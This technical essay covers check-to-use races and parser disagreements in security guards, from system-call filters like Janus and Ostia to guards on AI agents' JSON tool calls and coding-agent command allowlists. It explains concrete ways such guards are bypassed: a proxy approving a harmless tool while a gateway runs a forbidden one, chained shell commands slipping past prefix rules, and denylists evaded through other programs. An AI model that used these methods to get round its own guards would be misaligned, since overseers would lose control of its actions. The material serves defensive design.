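Janus, which researchers first described in 1996, was such a filter. Garfinkel (2003), in *Traps and Pitfalls*, compares it to a firewall between a program and the operating system. The version he helped build had a small module inside the kernel and a monitor, an ordinary program that read a policy listing the files and network resources to allow. When a program asked to open a file, the following happened:

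1. The module intercepted the call, suspended the program and notified the monitor.
2. The monitor asked the module for the details of the call and compared them with the policy.
3. The monitor told the module to allow or deny the call.
4. If the answer was yes, the kernel carried out the original call. Otherwise the program received an error.

A successful call to open a file gives the program a descriptor, a number that stands for the open file. Janus didn't check later reads and writes through the descriptor, since it had already checked the call that opened the file. This kept Janus reasonably fast.

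The monitor corresponds to a guard and the kernel to an executor. According to MIT's notes, the main difficulty is that a system call doesn't contain all the information needed to judge it. For example, the monitor can't tell whether the file name `x` is harmless without knowing which folder the program is working in, or whether descriptor 5 is harmless without knowing what 5 refers to at that moment.

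### The mistakes that Garfinkel found

Garfinkel sorted the errors he and his colleagues had made into five classes. One was copying the operating system's state or behaviour incorrectly. For example, a policy might let a web server receive connections on a certain port over TCP but not over UDP. Janus recorded each socket's type when the program created it, and looked up that record later. But the code didn't account for a system call that makes an existing descriptor number refer to something else. Descriptor 7 could therefore refer to a UDP socket while Janus still listed it as TCP. Experienced Unix programmers had written this code, and its reviewers missed the mistake for several years. The fix was to get the descriptor's current socket type from the kernel.

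Janus also used its own code to resolve file paths, and it got some cases wrong. For example, two programs can have different root directories, so the same path can lead to different files. This is a parser disagreement, and the remedy was again to use the kernel's own code, which also made the monitor several hundred lines shorter.

Another class of mistake was overlooking indirect paths to a resource. A program that isn't allowed to open files can still create one by crashing, because the kernel may save a copy of its memory to disk. Programs can also pass each other open file descriptors. If one program can read secrets and another can use the network, together they can leak the secrets even though neither could alone. Similarly, MCP tools that are safe individually can be dangerous together.

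A filter can also go wrong by forbidding a few dangerous calls in a complicated interface and assuming that the rest are safe. Garfinkel describes three attempts to deal with symbolic links:

- Forbidding a program to create links to protected files left the links that already existed.
- Forbidding it to create or rename any link still let it rename the folder that contained one.
- Refusing to open a file through a link covered only the last part of the path, and any folder earlier in the path could be a link too.

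He concluded that forbidding calls could not solve this problem in general.

A filter can do damage even when it correctly denies a system call. Many programs start with administrator rights and use a system call to give them up. If a filter denies that call and the program ignores the error, the program continues with full rights. Garfinkel found several common FreeBSD programs that would have done this. He recommended allowing such calls or stopping the program. A tool-call guard that blocks one step of a task and lets the agent continue creates a similar risk, for instance if the blocked step was meant to revoke someone's access.

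### Facts that change after the check

The remaining class was the gap between check and use. Suppose the file `draft` is a link to the file `notes`, and a policy lets a program write to both but only read `records`.

| Step | Where `draft` leads |
|---|---|
| The program asks to open `draft` for writing | `notes` |
| Janus checks both names and allows the call | `notes` |
| A second program replaces the link | `records` |
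| The kernel opens `draft` for writing | `records` |

The program can now write to a file that it is only allowed to read, even though Janus and the kernel interpreted every character in the request the same way.

Many tools tried to prevent this by finding the real location first and checking that. Garfinkel points out that this doesn't help, because another program can then turn the real location, or a folder above it, into a link.

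The request can change too. The file name in a request is stored in the program's own memory, and the kernel reads it only when it carries out the call. Threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, share that memory, so one thread can change the name while another waits for the monitor's answer. Janus solved this by copying the name into kernel memory, where the monitor and the kernel both read the same copy. The copying took up about a quarter of the module's code. It protected the text of a request, but it couldn't stop changes to what a name referred to or which folder a thread was working in, so Janus didn't support programs with several threads.

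### Watson's tests of system-call wrappers

In *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), Watson tested whether attackers could exploit these gaps in practice. A wrapper is code that runs immediately before or after a system call to check, change or record it. Watson got past the protections of all three wrapper systems he examined: the Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit (GSWTK), CerbNG, and Systrace, which came with the operating systems OpenBSD and NetBSD.

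Of the 23 wrappers that came with GSWTK and were relevant to his tests, 16 had at least one vulnerability. He confirmed the attack on some and identified the others by reading their code. The sound wrappers he lists relied only on facts that the program couldn't alter during the call, such as the number that identifies the type of call or the kernel's record of the program's rights.

The gaps in GSWTK often lasted only 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, which is less than five millionths of a second on Watson's machine. Systrace consults a separate program, as Janus did, and its gaps exceeded 100,000 cycles. His attacks succeeded every time on all the systems, however long the gap. Making a gap shorter is therefore a poor defence against an attacker who can run code on the same machine.

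Watson also showed that the gap affects logging and argument replacement, not only permission checks. A wrapper can log one command while the kernel runs another, so an IDS that relies on the log misses the attack. Replacing a dangerous argument with a safe one can also fail if the program can change the replacement before the kernel reads it, so normalization works only when the sender can no longer alter the normalized copy.

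Developers had tried to protect the arguments while keeping the wrappers. CerbNG made the relevant memory read-only during a call, but legitimate programs may keep other data in the same block of memory and fail when they can't write to it. Watson found flaws in this protection too. Copying every argument into the kernel avoids that problem, but it takes time and doesn't prevent changes to what the arguments refer to.

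Watson concluded that wrappers are in the wrong place. The kernel uses locks to stop one task from changing an object while another is using it, but a wrapper runs outside the code that holds those locks. The check has to happen inside the kernel, where the object is used, while the lock is held. By 2007 Linux, FreeBSD and Mac OS X all had frameworks for adding security checks inside the kernel, though not all of them held locks during every check. Watson didn't expect these frameworks to end all such flaws, but they gave developers a way to avoid the ones that wrappers can't.

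### A checker that performs the operation itself

Another solution leaves most of the checking outside the kernel. In Janus, the monitor approved a call and the kernel then carried out the program's original request. In *Ostia* (Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum, 2004), the checker carries out the request instead. A program in Ostia can't open files or network connections itself. It sends a request to the checker, which consults the policy, opens the file and hands over the descriptor. The program then reads and writes the file directly.

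This removes the gaps that come from shared memory and shared working folders, because the checker uses its own copy of the request and its own record of the folder. Other programs can still replace files and links, so the checker has to open files carefully, for example by following a path one folder at a time and examining each step before taking the next. Few ordinary programs do this, and a filter that can only allow or deny calls can't make them do it. Garfinkel and colleagues describe their checker as a proxy that normalizes calls, which is similar to what the 2001 traffic normalizer did with packets.

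They compared Ostia with J2, the version of Janus that Garfinkel had written about a year earlier:

| Test | No filter | J2 | Ostia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening one file | 3.9 µs | 20.4 µs | 31.2 µs |
| Serving 5,000 web pages | 10.85 s | 10.88 s | 10.90 s |
| Unpacking and compiling a small program | 8.12 s | 8.78 s | 10.11 s |
| Opening and closing a million files, divided among 100 processes | 3.9 s | 376 s | 31.9 s |

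Ostia takes longer to open each file, but most programs open few files relative to their other work. Compiling, which opens many files, was meant as a worst case and took about 25% longer. J2 performed badly with 100 processes because they all had to wait for one monitor, whereas Ostia gave each process its own checker. Ostia also needed only 200 lines of C in the kernel, against 1,400 for J2, and could run multithreaded programs. The paper measures performance but supports its security claims by reasoning about the design, without a test like Watson's.

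Linux now has a mechanism that can work either way. The kernel can suspend a system call and pass the details to a supervising program. The Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns that this mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions", because an attacker could rewrite the arguments while the call waits for approval. The supervisor can safely let a call continue only if something else, such as the kernel's own checks, would stop a harmful version of it. Alternatively, it can perform the call itself and give the calling program the resulting descriptor, as Ostia did.

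A newer Linux call, `openat2`, lets a program require that a file path stay inside a certain folder or contain no links. The kernel enforces the condition while it follows the path, so no gap remains between finding the file and opening it. An MCP file server on Linux could use it to make sure that the file it opens is in a permitted folder.

Many programs still check a name and then use it, a problem usually called TOCTOU, short for "time of check to time of use". *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (Naeem and Henry, 2026) studies it mainly in container runtimes, the programs that set up the isolated environments in which many agents run code. In a 2021 flaw in runc, a widely used runtime, the gap between check and use typically lasted at most 28 millionths of a second, and the attack succeeded in 603 of 2,000 ordinary runs. When the researchers used their tool, Chronos, to hold the critical call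 until the attacker's change was complete, the attack succeeded in all 100 runs.

This matters for testing because an attack on vulnerable software can fail just by coming too late. In trials where the change missed the gap, simpler test programs wrongly classified vulnerable software as fixed more than 800 times. Chronos also helped uncover incomplete repairs in two other programs, chrony and rpm, where the repaired code still looked up some paths by name. A descriptor is safer because it keeps referring to the same file whatever happens to the name.

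### Gaps between an agent's tool calls

An agent often checks something with one tool call and acts on the answer with another, and the answer can change in between. For example, an agent might find a free hour in a calendar, but somebody else might take that hour before the agent books a meeting. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first dedicated study of this problem in agents.

TOCTOU-Bench consists of the 66 tasks from AgentDojo that need at least two tool calls. AgentDojo is a test environment with simulated bank, chat, travel and office accounts. The benchmark labels a task vulnerable if, in the correct sequence of calls, one call reads something and a later call depends on it not having changed. Of the 66 tasks, 56 have this label, which means that something could go wrong between the calls, not that an attack succeeded.

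They tested three defences, mainly with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

- Prompt rewriting has a language model reword the user's request before the agent plans its work, so that the agent is less likely to rely on old information.
- State monitoring compares the agent's sequence of calls with a list of risky pairs. GPT-4o made the list beforehand from the descriptions of the tools. If the next call would complete a risky pair, the monitor stops it and alerts the user.
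- Tool fusing combines a risky pair into one tool, so the model doesn't have to read the first result and write a second call.

Prompt rewriting only reduced the number of tasks with a vulnerable plan from 55 to 53. Lilienthal and Hong think this is because the requests were too explicit to leave the agent much choice of tools. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable cases when given the benchmark's correct sequences and 14% when given the agent's own. It used only the tools' descriptions, whereas the researchers also considered the request and the plan when they labelled the tasks.

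Tool fusing, which was measured by the time between the two calls, did much better. In the chat environment, it cut the average time from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. With all three defences together, the time fell by 95%, and the share of completed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%.

That last result is hard to interpret. On 66 tasks, it is a drop from about eight vulnerable runs to about five, and the paper doesn't explain why only 12% of runs were vulnerable when 55 of the 66 plans were. Perhaps the 12% includes only the cases that the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is also about eight. If so, both percentages leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

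The shorter gap helps more against accidents than against attackers. If other people's changes arrive at random, about 95% fewer of them will fall within a gap that is 95% shorter. But even 0.07 seconds is more than ten thousand times as long as the gaps Watson exploited in GSWTK. His attacker had the advantage of running on the same machine, while an outsider who edits a shared calendar usually can't tell when the agent is reading it.

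Even when two tools are fused, the service behind them may still receive two separate requests. To close the gap, the service has to check the condition and make the change in one step. Suppose the guard approves the cancellation of reservation K4T9QX after reading version 12 of the booking. It could attach the version number to the call, and the database could cancel the booking only if it is still at version 12. If somebody has changed the booking, the agent gets an error and has to check again. This is the counterpart of a check inside the kernel, and it works however long the gap is, even if a person takes minutes to approve the call.

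### Approvals that come too late or last too long

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users at startup whether they trust the project folder they have opened, because a project can contain harmful code. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, reports that versions before 1.0.111 could run code from the project before the user had accepted. The attack required the user to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder, which is the situation the question is meant for.

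Two other flaws let a project act before the user had confirmed trust. The first, described in MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) and fixed in the earlier version 1.0.39, let project code run on machines with recent versions of Yarn, a program that manages software packages. The second let a malicious project send out data, including the user's access keys for Anthropic's services. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reports that version 2.0.65 fixed it.

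Rashidi treats the October flaw as a race between a check and an action. Strictly, though, the agent acted before the user answered, so no fact changed after a check. The flaw is closer to IIS's mistake of checking an address before fully decoding it. It is also simpler to fix than a true check-to-use gap, since the agent only has to wait for the answer before running anything from the project. But the same moment has needed three fixes, which suggests that developers can easily overlook one of the ways a program starts other code.

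Rashidi surveys 39 papers on securing agents' actions and argues that several of the problems they describe all arise because a system checks an authorization once and then trusts it forever. *Mind the Gap* describes one example. Another comes from a study of ten open-source browser agents, which found that a web page can change after an agent has planned its next click. Rashidi also includes permissions that stay valid after the subtask they were meant for, and plugins that a user approves once and never reviews again.

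Tool poisoning in MCP can also exploit the gap between check and use. A client may check a tool's description when it first connects and rely on it for every later call, although the server can change the tool at any time. Rashidi found that the papers on MCP and those on check-to-use gaps don't cite each other, and suggests that checking again immediately before use might address both problems. The evidence for this divide is thin because it comes from only two papers on check-to-use gaps and four on MCP, and Rashidi acknowledges that the search may have missed others.

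The shared diagnosis is convincing, but the shared remedy, a second check, shortens the gap between check and use without closing it, as the system-call filters showed. The client can compare a remote tool's current description with the one the user approved, but the server's operator can change what the tool does without changing the description. The client can't inspect the code on the server, so no check of the description, however late, can detect that change.

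## JSON tool calls read by both a guard and an executor

A guard and an executor can read the same JSON tool call differently, much as a firewall and a web server can read one HTTP request differently. The JSON standard lets parsers differ in several ways, even though the format has very few rules and arguments such as `{"reservation_id": "K4T9QX"}` seem to have only one meaning. A guard and an executor often use different parsers, and if these derive different calls from the same text, the guard approves one call and the executor runs another.

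### What the JSON standard leaves open

A JSON object is a set of names, each with a value. Bray (2017) writes in the current standard, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (RFC 8259), that the names within an object "SHOULD be unique". This is a recommendation that allows exceptions, so an object that uses a name twice is still valid JSON. Bray calls the behaviour of software that receives such an object "unpredictable". Many parsers keep only the last value, others report an error, and some return all the values.

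This gap was already known in 2013, when Bray's *JSON Lesson* compared three definitions of JSON. The format's own website didn't mention repeated names, the internet standard of the time advised against them, and the JavaScript standard let the last value win. Crockford (2013), who designed JSON, wrote in *JSON Duplicate Keys* that the "should" in the advice against repeated names would ideally become a "must", "but we can't". He blamed programmers who had treated the recommendation as optional. He suggested that parsers either reject repeated names or keep the last value, and somebody objected that keeping the last value would let one person overwrite another's data. The 2017 standard doesn't require either behavior and only describes what parsers do. Thomson and Schinazi warn about this effect, in which tolerating an error makes it permanent.

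The standard also lets each parser limit the size and precision of numbers. Many parsers store numbers with 53 binary digits of precision, which is enough for every whole number up to 2⁵³ (9,007,199,254,740,992) but only every second one just above that. Such a parser rounds 9007199254740993 to 9007199254740992. If an airline used booking numbers this long, a guard that kept every digit could approve cancelling one booking and an executor that rounded could cancel a different one, even with no attacker involved.

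A sender can also write any character in a JSON string as an escape code, as in web addresses. Bray warns that programs which compare names without decoding them may wrongly treat equal names as different. Finally, a parser must accept all valid JSON but "MAY accept non-JSON forms or extensions", so one parser can find a call in text that another rejects.

### What a schema checks

A tool's schema narrows down what its arguments may look like. Most schemas are written in JSON Schema, a language that is itself based on JSON. A simple schema for the cancellation tool might be:

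```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reservation_id": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["reservation_id"]
}
```

A validator, the program that compares arguments with a schema, rejects a call if its `reservation_id` is missing or is a number. But it accepts a call that has a valid `reservation_id` and an extra field called `notes`. In JSON Schema (2022), the keyword `properties` applies only to fields that appear in both the schema and the call. A separate keyword, `additionalProperties`, controls undeclared fields, and a schema that omits it allows any such field with any value.

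Models sometimes add such fields unprompted. dottxt, a company whose software controls the format of model output, gives the example of a helpful-looking "notes" field that no program is written to handle. The field passes validation but causes problems later. A guard that checks only the declared fields misses the extra one, but the executor may use it.

Other keywords also check less than their names suggest. `maxLength` limits the length of a string but accepts a number of any size, unless the schema also requires a string. A pattern for "six capital letters or digits" accepts any longer text that contains six of them in a row, because JSON Schema requires validators to accept a match anywhere in the text unless the pattern marks the start and end.

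Schema validation can't detect or fix every problem in a tool call. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft of a future standard, distinguishes the JSON text, which is a series of bytes, from the value that a parser produces from it. A schema describes the value, so if the parser has already discarded one of two repeated names, the validator can't detect that there were two. The draft leaves the behaviour in this case undefined. Validation keywords may depend only on the schema and the input, so no schema can establish whether K4T9QX belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Keywords also may not change the input, so an undeclared field that passes validation is still there afterwards.

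The draft comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The IETF's *JSON Schema Working Group Charter* (2026) notes that JSON Schema has appeared in at least five drafts but never as a finished standard. The working group's tasks include addressing security concerns, and it plans to request publication by the end of May 2027, according to the IETF's *JSON Schema (jsonschema)* (2026). In July, JSON Schema (2026), the project that maintains the language, described the draft as little more than an edit of the 2020 edition, so guards can't count on stricter defaults soon.

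### Two flaws in MCP software

In February 2026 the maintainers of the MCP Go SDK, a library for building MCP clients and servers in the programming language Go, fixed how it handles upper and lower case in field names. MCP messages use the JSON-RPC format, which defines exact field names. OSV's *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026) explains that the library used Go's standard JSON decoder, which ignores case when it matches names. It therefore accepted messages that the TypeScript and Python versions would reject.

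A filter in front of a Go server might search for the exact names and fail to recognise such a message. The advisory doesn't discuss logs, but a filter that doesn't recognise a tool call might not log it, so the server could run a tool with no record in the filter's log. The NVD's *CVE-2026-27896*, the US government's record of the flaw, classifies it as an "Interpretation Conflict" and lists a severity of 7.0 out of 10.

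Version 1.3.1 of the library removed the known disagreement between parsers by replacing the decoder with a case-sensitive one, but the change introduced a new disagreement. Three weeks later the maintainers published another advisory. According to GitLab's entry on it (2026), the new decoder treated some names as equal even though they differed by an invisible character.

The same looseness did more harm in Envoy AI Gateway, an open-source program that routes requests to MCP servers. GCVE's *Envoy AI Proxy* (2026) describes a demonstration by Doyensec, the security company that had also reported the Go flaw. Doyensec sent requests through a proxy that enforced a list of forbidden tools, then through the gateway to an MCP server. The proxy followed the MCP specification and blocked a direct request for a forbidden tool. Doyensec then sent a message in which the proxy read the name of a harmless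 greeting tool and approved it. The gateway read the forbidden tool's name from the same message and sent the server a new message naming only that tool, which the server ran.

A strict parser on the server would not have helped, because the message it received was valid. The proxy's log recorded the greeting tool as allowed, while the server's log recorded that the forbidden tool had run. Each log was accurate about what its program had read. The proxy had also logged the whole request, so an investigator could have worked out what had happened, but anyone who checked only the list of allowed and blocked tools would have found nothing wrong.

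The 2001 traffic normalizer rewrote packets before the monitor read them. The gateway also normalized the message, but it sat behind the filter, so it changed what the filter had already approved. IIS made the same ordering mistake when it decoded a path after checking it.

GitLab's *Envoy AI Proxy* (2026) lists version 0.6.0 as the fixed version. GCVE's entry recommends that the gateway match names exactly, reject unknown fields in the parts of a message that the protocol reserves, and rewrite messages only when it has to. GitLab rates the severity at only 3.7 out of 10, perhaps because the flaw matters only to organisations that rely on a separate filter in front of the gateway. Anyone who knew the trick could bypass that filter.

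MCP's July 2026 rule requires servers to compare the tool name in the HTTP header with the one in the body, but this covers only part of the problem. Envoy AI Gateway shortens tool names before it forwards a call, so it would also have to write a new header, using the name from its own parse of the call. The rule then helps only if the gateway itself compares the original header with the body.

More disagreements of this kind probably remain, since *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) found that most pairs of parsers it tested disagreed on some inputs. It also found that a design that parses each call once and passes on the result stopped all 7,412 inputs crafted to defeat it.

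### Who writes the bytes

A network attacker writes her own packets, but an outsider who plants text in a web page or support ticket can influence a tool call's arguments only through the model. When the harness then re-encodes the call, it usually removes duplicate keys and unusual character escapes.

In Doyensec's demonstration, a test program rather than a model sent the messages straight to the proxy. This proves that the proxy and the gateway interpreted them differently, but not that an outsider could exploit the difference through an agent. Some attackers don't need the model, though. A compromised gateway or other component on the path can rewrite a call after the model has written it. An attacker can also connect directly to a public MCP server, which has no way to verify that the client is an agent. The Go advisory accordingly describes the attacker as a malicious "peer", meaning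 any program that communicates with the library.

How much the disagreement matters therefore depends on where the guard is. A guard inside the harness mostly receives text that a model wrote, but one at the entrance to an organisation's tool servers must handle any input that a WAF must handle.

### Stricter JSON

The simplest defence is to forbid ambiguous messages. Bray (2015), in *The I-JSON Message Format* (RFC 7493), defines a restricted version of JSON for this purpose. An I-JSON message must use UTF-8, must not contain invalid characters, and must not repeat a name within an object. Names are compared after decoding, so writing one with escape sequences doesn't get around the ban. For numbers, Bray only recommends staying within the range and precision that most parsers support, and advises senders to put longer numbers in strings. An airline that writes its reservation numbers as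 text, like K4T9QX, already avoids the rounding problem.

Bray (2015) explained on his blog that security specialists worried about attackers who use repeated names and malformed characters against login and encryption protocols. He wrote that designers can stop worrying about this class of attack if a protocol requires I-JSON "and the receiver checks that". The check has to happen inside the parser, because once an ordinary parser has discarded one of the two values of a repeated name, the program that called it has no way to detect the loss.

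I-JSON would not have prevented either of the 2026 flaws, because it treats names that differ only in case as different names and so allows a message to contain both. Bray also recommends that receivers ignore fields they don't recognise. Protocols change after people have started using them, and a program that rejects every new field stops working whenever somebody adds one. For a guard, this advice is dangerous if "ignore" means leaving the field in the message, because the field can still influence an executor that recognises it.

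Canonical JSON goes further and gives each value exactly one spelling. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (RFC 8785), start from data that satisfies I-JSON. They remove the spaces between elements, sort the names in every object, write each character and number in a fixed way, and encode the result in UTF-8. For example:

| As written | Canonical form |
|---|---|
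| `4.50` | `4.5` |
| `2e-3` | `0.002` |
| `333333333.33333329` | `333333333.3333333` |
| `{ "reservation_id": "K4T9QX", "reason": "illness" }` | `{"reason":"illness","reservation_id":"K4T9QX"}` |

The scheme's main purpose is to support digital signatures, which are codes computed from a text with a secret key. A signature check fails if the text has changed at all, even by an added space, so both sides need to use the same form of the text. A guard could use the scheme to bind its approval to a call. It would convert the call it read to canonical form and sign the result. The executor would convert the call it read and check the signature against that. If the two had read different calls, the canonical forms would differ and the executor would refuse to run the call, so the system would fail closed.

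This works only if the executor acts on the same parsed value that it verified. Rundgren and colleagues also require the recipient to first parse the data and confirm that it is I-JSON, then check that it follows the application's own rules, then verify the signature, stopping if any step fails. Their document is informational, not an official standard. It doesn't convert the two ways of writing é to a single form, and it doesn't specify which fields a call may contain.

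### Closed schemas

A closed schema sets `additionalProperties` to `false`, which makes it an allowlist of field names: a call with any undeclared field fails validation. In the cancellation tool, a call with a `notes` field would fail. A call with a second `reservation_id` in different letter case would also fail, provided that the validator is case-sensitive.

The setting applies only to the object where it appears, so an argument that is itself an object, such as a passenger's address, needs its own `additionalProperties`. A tool's schema also covers only the arguments. The Envoy demonstration switched the tool's name, which is in the part of the message that MCP defines, so GCVE's recommendations include rejecting unknown fields there too.

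Closed schemas are less flexible than open ones. dottxt recommends them for most production uses but notes that some tools need an open container, for instance for data whose fields vary by supplier. When a tool's owner adds an optional argument, every guard with the old schema refuses calls that use it. A guard could avoid this by always fetching the latest schema from the tool server, but then a malicious server could declare any fields at all. It's safer for the guard to keep a reviewed copy, even though this causes some false positives after an update.

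### Parsing once and passing on the result

All these defences still let the guard and the executor parse the same text separately. The alternative is to parse it once and give both of them the result. For the cancellation of K4T9QX, this could work as follows:

1. The model writes `{"reservation_id": "K4T9QX"}`. The harness decodes this text with a strict parser that refuses repeated names.
2. The harness builds a new object from the reviewed schema. It copies the reservation number into it, and refuses the call if the model's text contains any other field.
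3. The guard receives the new object, looks up K4T9QX and finds that it belongs to the customer. It approves the call and writes the log entry from the same object.
4. The executor receives that object and cancels K4T9QX. It never receives the model's original text.

The log entry now matches what the executor runs, because the guard, the log and the executor all use the same reading of the call. That reading may still be wrong. If the parser rounds a long number, the guard checks the rounded number and the executor cancels the booking with that number. The harness must also prevent other code from changing the parsed object between steps 3 and 4, since Watson's attacks on system-call wrappers succeeded by changing arguments after the check. If an argument is a string that contains more JSON, the harness has to parse that too, because the outer parser doesn't parse JSON inside strings.

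In step 2, the harness could drop an undeclared field instead of refusing the call. This causes fewer interruptions but can change what the call does. Suppose the model adds an undeclared `dry_run` field to find out what cancelling a booking would cost without actually cancelling it. If the harness drops the field, the executor cancels the booking. Refusing the call instead lets the model read the error and try again.

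The design is easy to implement when one organisation runs the harness, the guard and the executor as a single program. It is harder when the executor is on another machine, because a parsed object exists only in a program's memory. The harness has to write the object out as new JSON text for the executor to parse. There are two parsers again, but the second receives only text that the harness's encoder produced, which contains each declared name once and no other names. Even a decoder that ignores letter case finds only one candidate for each field, as long as the schema doesn't declare two names that differ only in case.

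Suppose the airline runs the harness and the guard, a cloud company runs a gateway, and a booking company runs the tool server. The airline can protect against ambiguous input from the model or the client without the other companies' help, by having the guard forward a newly written message that contains only what it checked. If the proxy in Doyensec's demonstration had done this, even the unfixed gateway would have received only the tool name that the proxy had checked. This doesn't protect against a gateway that changes the call afterwards.

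To detect that, the airline has to sign the call. The signature should cover the call's ID as well as its contents, so that nobody can reuse an approval for a later call. The booking company then has to verify the signature, which means managing keys for every customer, though it gains little from this. The cloud company has to stop altering calls on the way, because a gateway that shortens tool names, as Envoy's does, breaks every signature unless it signs the new version itself. If the gateway does sign calls, the airline has to trust it as much as its own guard. The airline could instead place its guard behind the gateway, but only if the gateway's owner allows it.

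If the other companies won't cooperate, the airline can at least ask the booking company for a record of the calls it ran and compare that record with the guard's log. In Doyensec's demonstration, this would have exposed the forbidden call, but only after the tool had run.

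## Lists of permitted and forbidden commands in coding agents

Parsing a tool call once gives the guard and the executor the same arguments. In a coding agent, though, the argument is often a shell command, which is a small program. The guard can have the exact text that the shell will run and still misjudge what the command will do.

Most coding agents let people write rules for handling commands. Each rule describes a group of commands and determines whether the agent runs them immediately, asks the user first, or never runs them.

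### Which rule wins

A rule in Claude Code usually names a tool and a pattern for the command. For example, `Bash(npm test *)` covers Bash shell commands that start with `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. Anthropic says Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule.

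Other agents resolve conflicts between rules differently. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, its coding agent Codex applies the strictest matching rule, but only to commands that run outside its sandbox. Docker's *Permissions* describes an agent that checks allow rules before ask rules. The open-source agent OpenCode applies the last matching rule, according to *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents.

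Suppose a developer writes three rules in this order: forbid `git push`, which publishes code; ask before `git commit`, which records a change; and allow all `git` commands.

| Agent | Rule that decides | `git push` | `git commit` | `git log` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Deny, then ask, then allow | Blocked | Asks | Runs |
| Codex | The strictest match | Blocked | Asks | Runs |
| Docker's agent | Deny, then allow, then ask | Blocked | Runs | Runs |
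| OpenCode | The last match | Runs | Runs | Runs |

In OpenCode, the developer would have to write the same rules in the opposite order to get the intended result. A team that copies its rules from one agent to another can therefore change what the rules permit without noticing.

Rules also come from several places, such as the user's own settings, the project folder and the employer. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists ways these layers can undermine each other. An old "always allow" may override a newer prohibition, or a hook (a script that users add to check tool calls) may approve a call that a rule forbids. The paper recommends that no later layer be able to turn a refusal into permission, and that a project's allow rules take effect only once the user trusts the folder. It also recommends that the harness decide all refusals before consulting anything else, but reports that its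 own harness doesn't yet do this.

In Claude Code, deny rules take precedence over hooks. However, on a computer without an organisation's settings or login, add-ons called mods can approve calls that a deny rule would block.

### Why the text of a command says little about its effect

A filter can read a port number directly from its field in a packet header, but it has to interpret a shell command. Before running a command, the shell replaces variables with their values and wildcards with the names of matching files, and it may run one command to produce part of another. The program that starts then interprets its own options, and its behaviour can depend on the current folder and on settings stored elsewhere. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* finds that interpreting a command as the shell does causes more trouble than the rules themselves.

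Claude Code has special cases for some of these effects. Some programs normally only read files but have options that overwrite or delete them, and a wildcard could expand to a file name that the program treats as such an option. In manual mode, Claude Code therefore prompts the user before running these programs with an unprotected wildcard. It also prompts the user when a command changes to another folder and then runs git, because git can run scripts it finds there.

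A second problem is that many programs can produce the same effect, so a denylist can fail even if the filter reads every command perfectly. Normalization helped with the many spellings of a web address, but it can't convert two different programs that delete a file into a common form. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, examined 1,709 real denylists. Among the lists meant to block a given type of file operation, 69.0 to 98.6% left another way to perform it, depending on the type.

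Firewall rules have an advantage over command rules because they specify the destination. A rule that closes a port applies to packets from any program. A rule that forbids a command leaves open other ways of reaching the same file or network.

### Matching the text, parsing it, or asking a person

The simplest guard compares the text of a command with each pattern. Suppose a user allows commands that begin with `npm test` and forbids `git push`, and the agent writes `npm test && git push`. The `&&` makes the shell run the second command if the first succeeds. A guard that checks only the beginning of the text finds the permitted command and lets both run.

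Claude Code and Codex avoid this mistake by parsing the line into `npm test` and `git push` and checking each part, so the rule against `git push` blocks the whole line. Claude Code also looks inside nested commands and removes certain wrappers, which are programs that only run another program, for example with a time limit. If a command sends its output to a file, Claude Code checks that file against the user's rules for editing files.

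Command parsers need continual updates to cover things that the shell or a program could already do. Claude Code began checking the files that a command reads through redirection only in version 2.1.257, and the files that one common output tool writes only in version 2.1.269.

If an allow rule fails to match a variant of a command, the user gets an unnecessary question, but if a deny rule fails to match it, the command may run unless another rule stops it. Claude Code therefore matches deny rules more broadly than allow rules. When a path goes through a symbolic link, an allow rule applies only if it matches both the requested path and the file it leads to, while a deny rule applies if it matches either one.

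Codex splits a script into separate commands only if the script is a plain chain of commands without variables, wildcards, redirection or loops. It applies its rules to anything more complicated as if it were a single command. OpenAI calls this conservative, which is true for allow rules, since permission for one command can't extend to a whole script that contains it. But a rule that forbids a command inside the script won't match either, so protection then depends on the sandbox or on a request for approval.

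The remaining option is to ask a person to approve whatever the guard can't classify. Claude Code does this with commands that it can't fully parse or that are longer than 10,000 characters. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, adopted the same approach after a flaw in its allowlist. NIST's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, published in January 2026, reports that some shell commands that weren't on the list could run without approval before version 2.3. According to Docker, which makes sandboxes for coding agents, Cursor now requires approval for anything its parser can't classify.

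The allowlist had failed open for those commands, but under the new rule it fails closed until somebody decides whether to allow them. BlackICE's alarm about unknown codes in web requests worked on a similar principle.

This is the best of the three methods for unfamiliar input, but it has two weaknesses. It works only when the parser detects that it can't parse a command, so a command that it misreads without an error never reaches a person. It also produces more approval requests, and people approve nearly all the requests they get.

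Cursor never presented the allowlist as a firm barrier. In October 2025, before the fix, Cursor wrote that it didn't consider the allowlist a security control. In May 2026, after the fix, it still described the list as "not a security guarantee". Cursor's current documentation describes all its approval settings as "best-effort guardrails".

### The rules people write

A list protects only as well as its rules, and many users write very broad ones. Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June. It adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so Anthropic considers such a rule practically equivalent to allowing everything.

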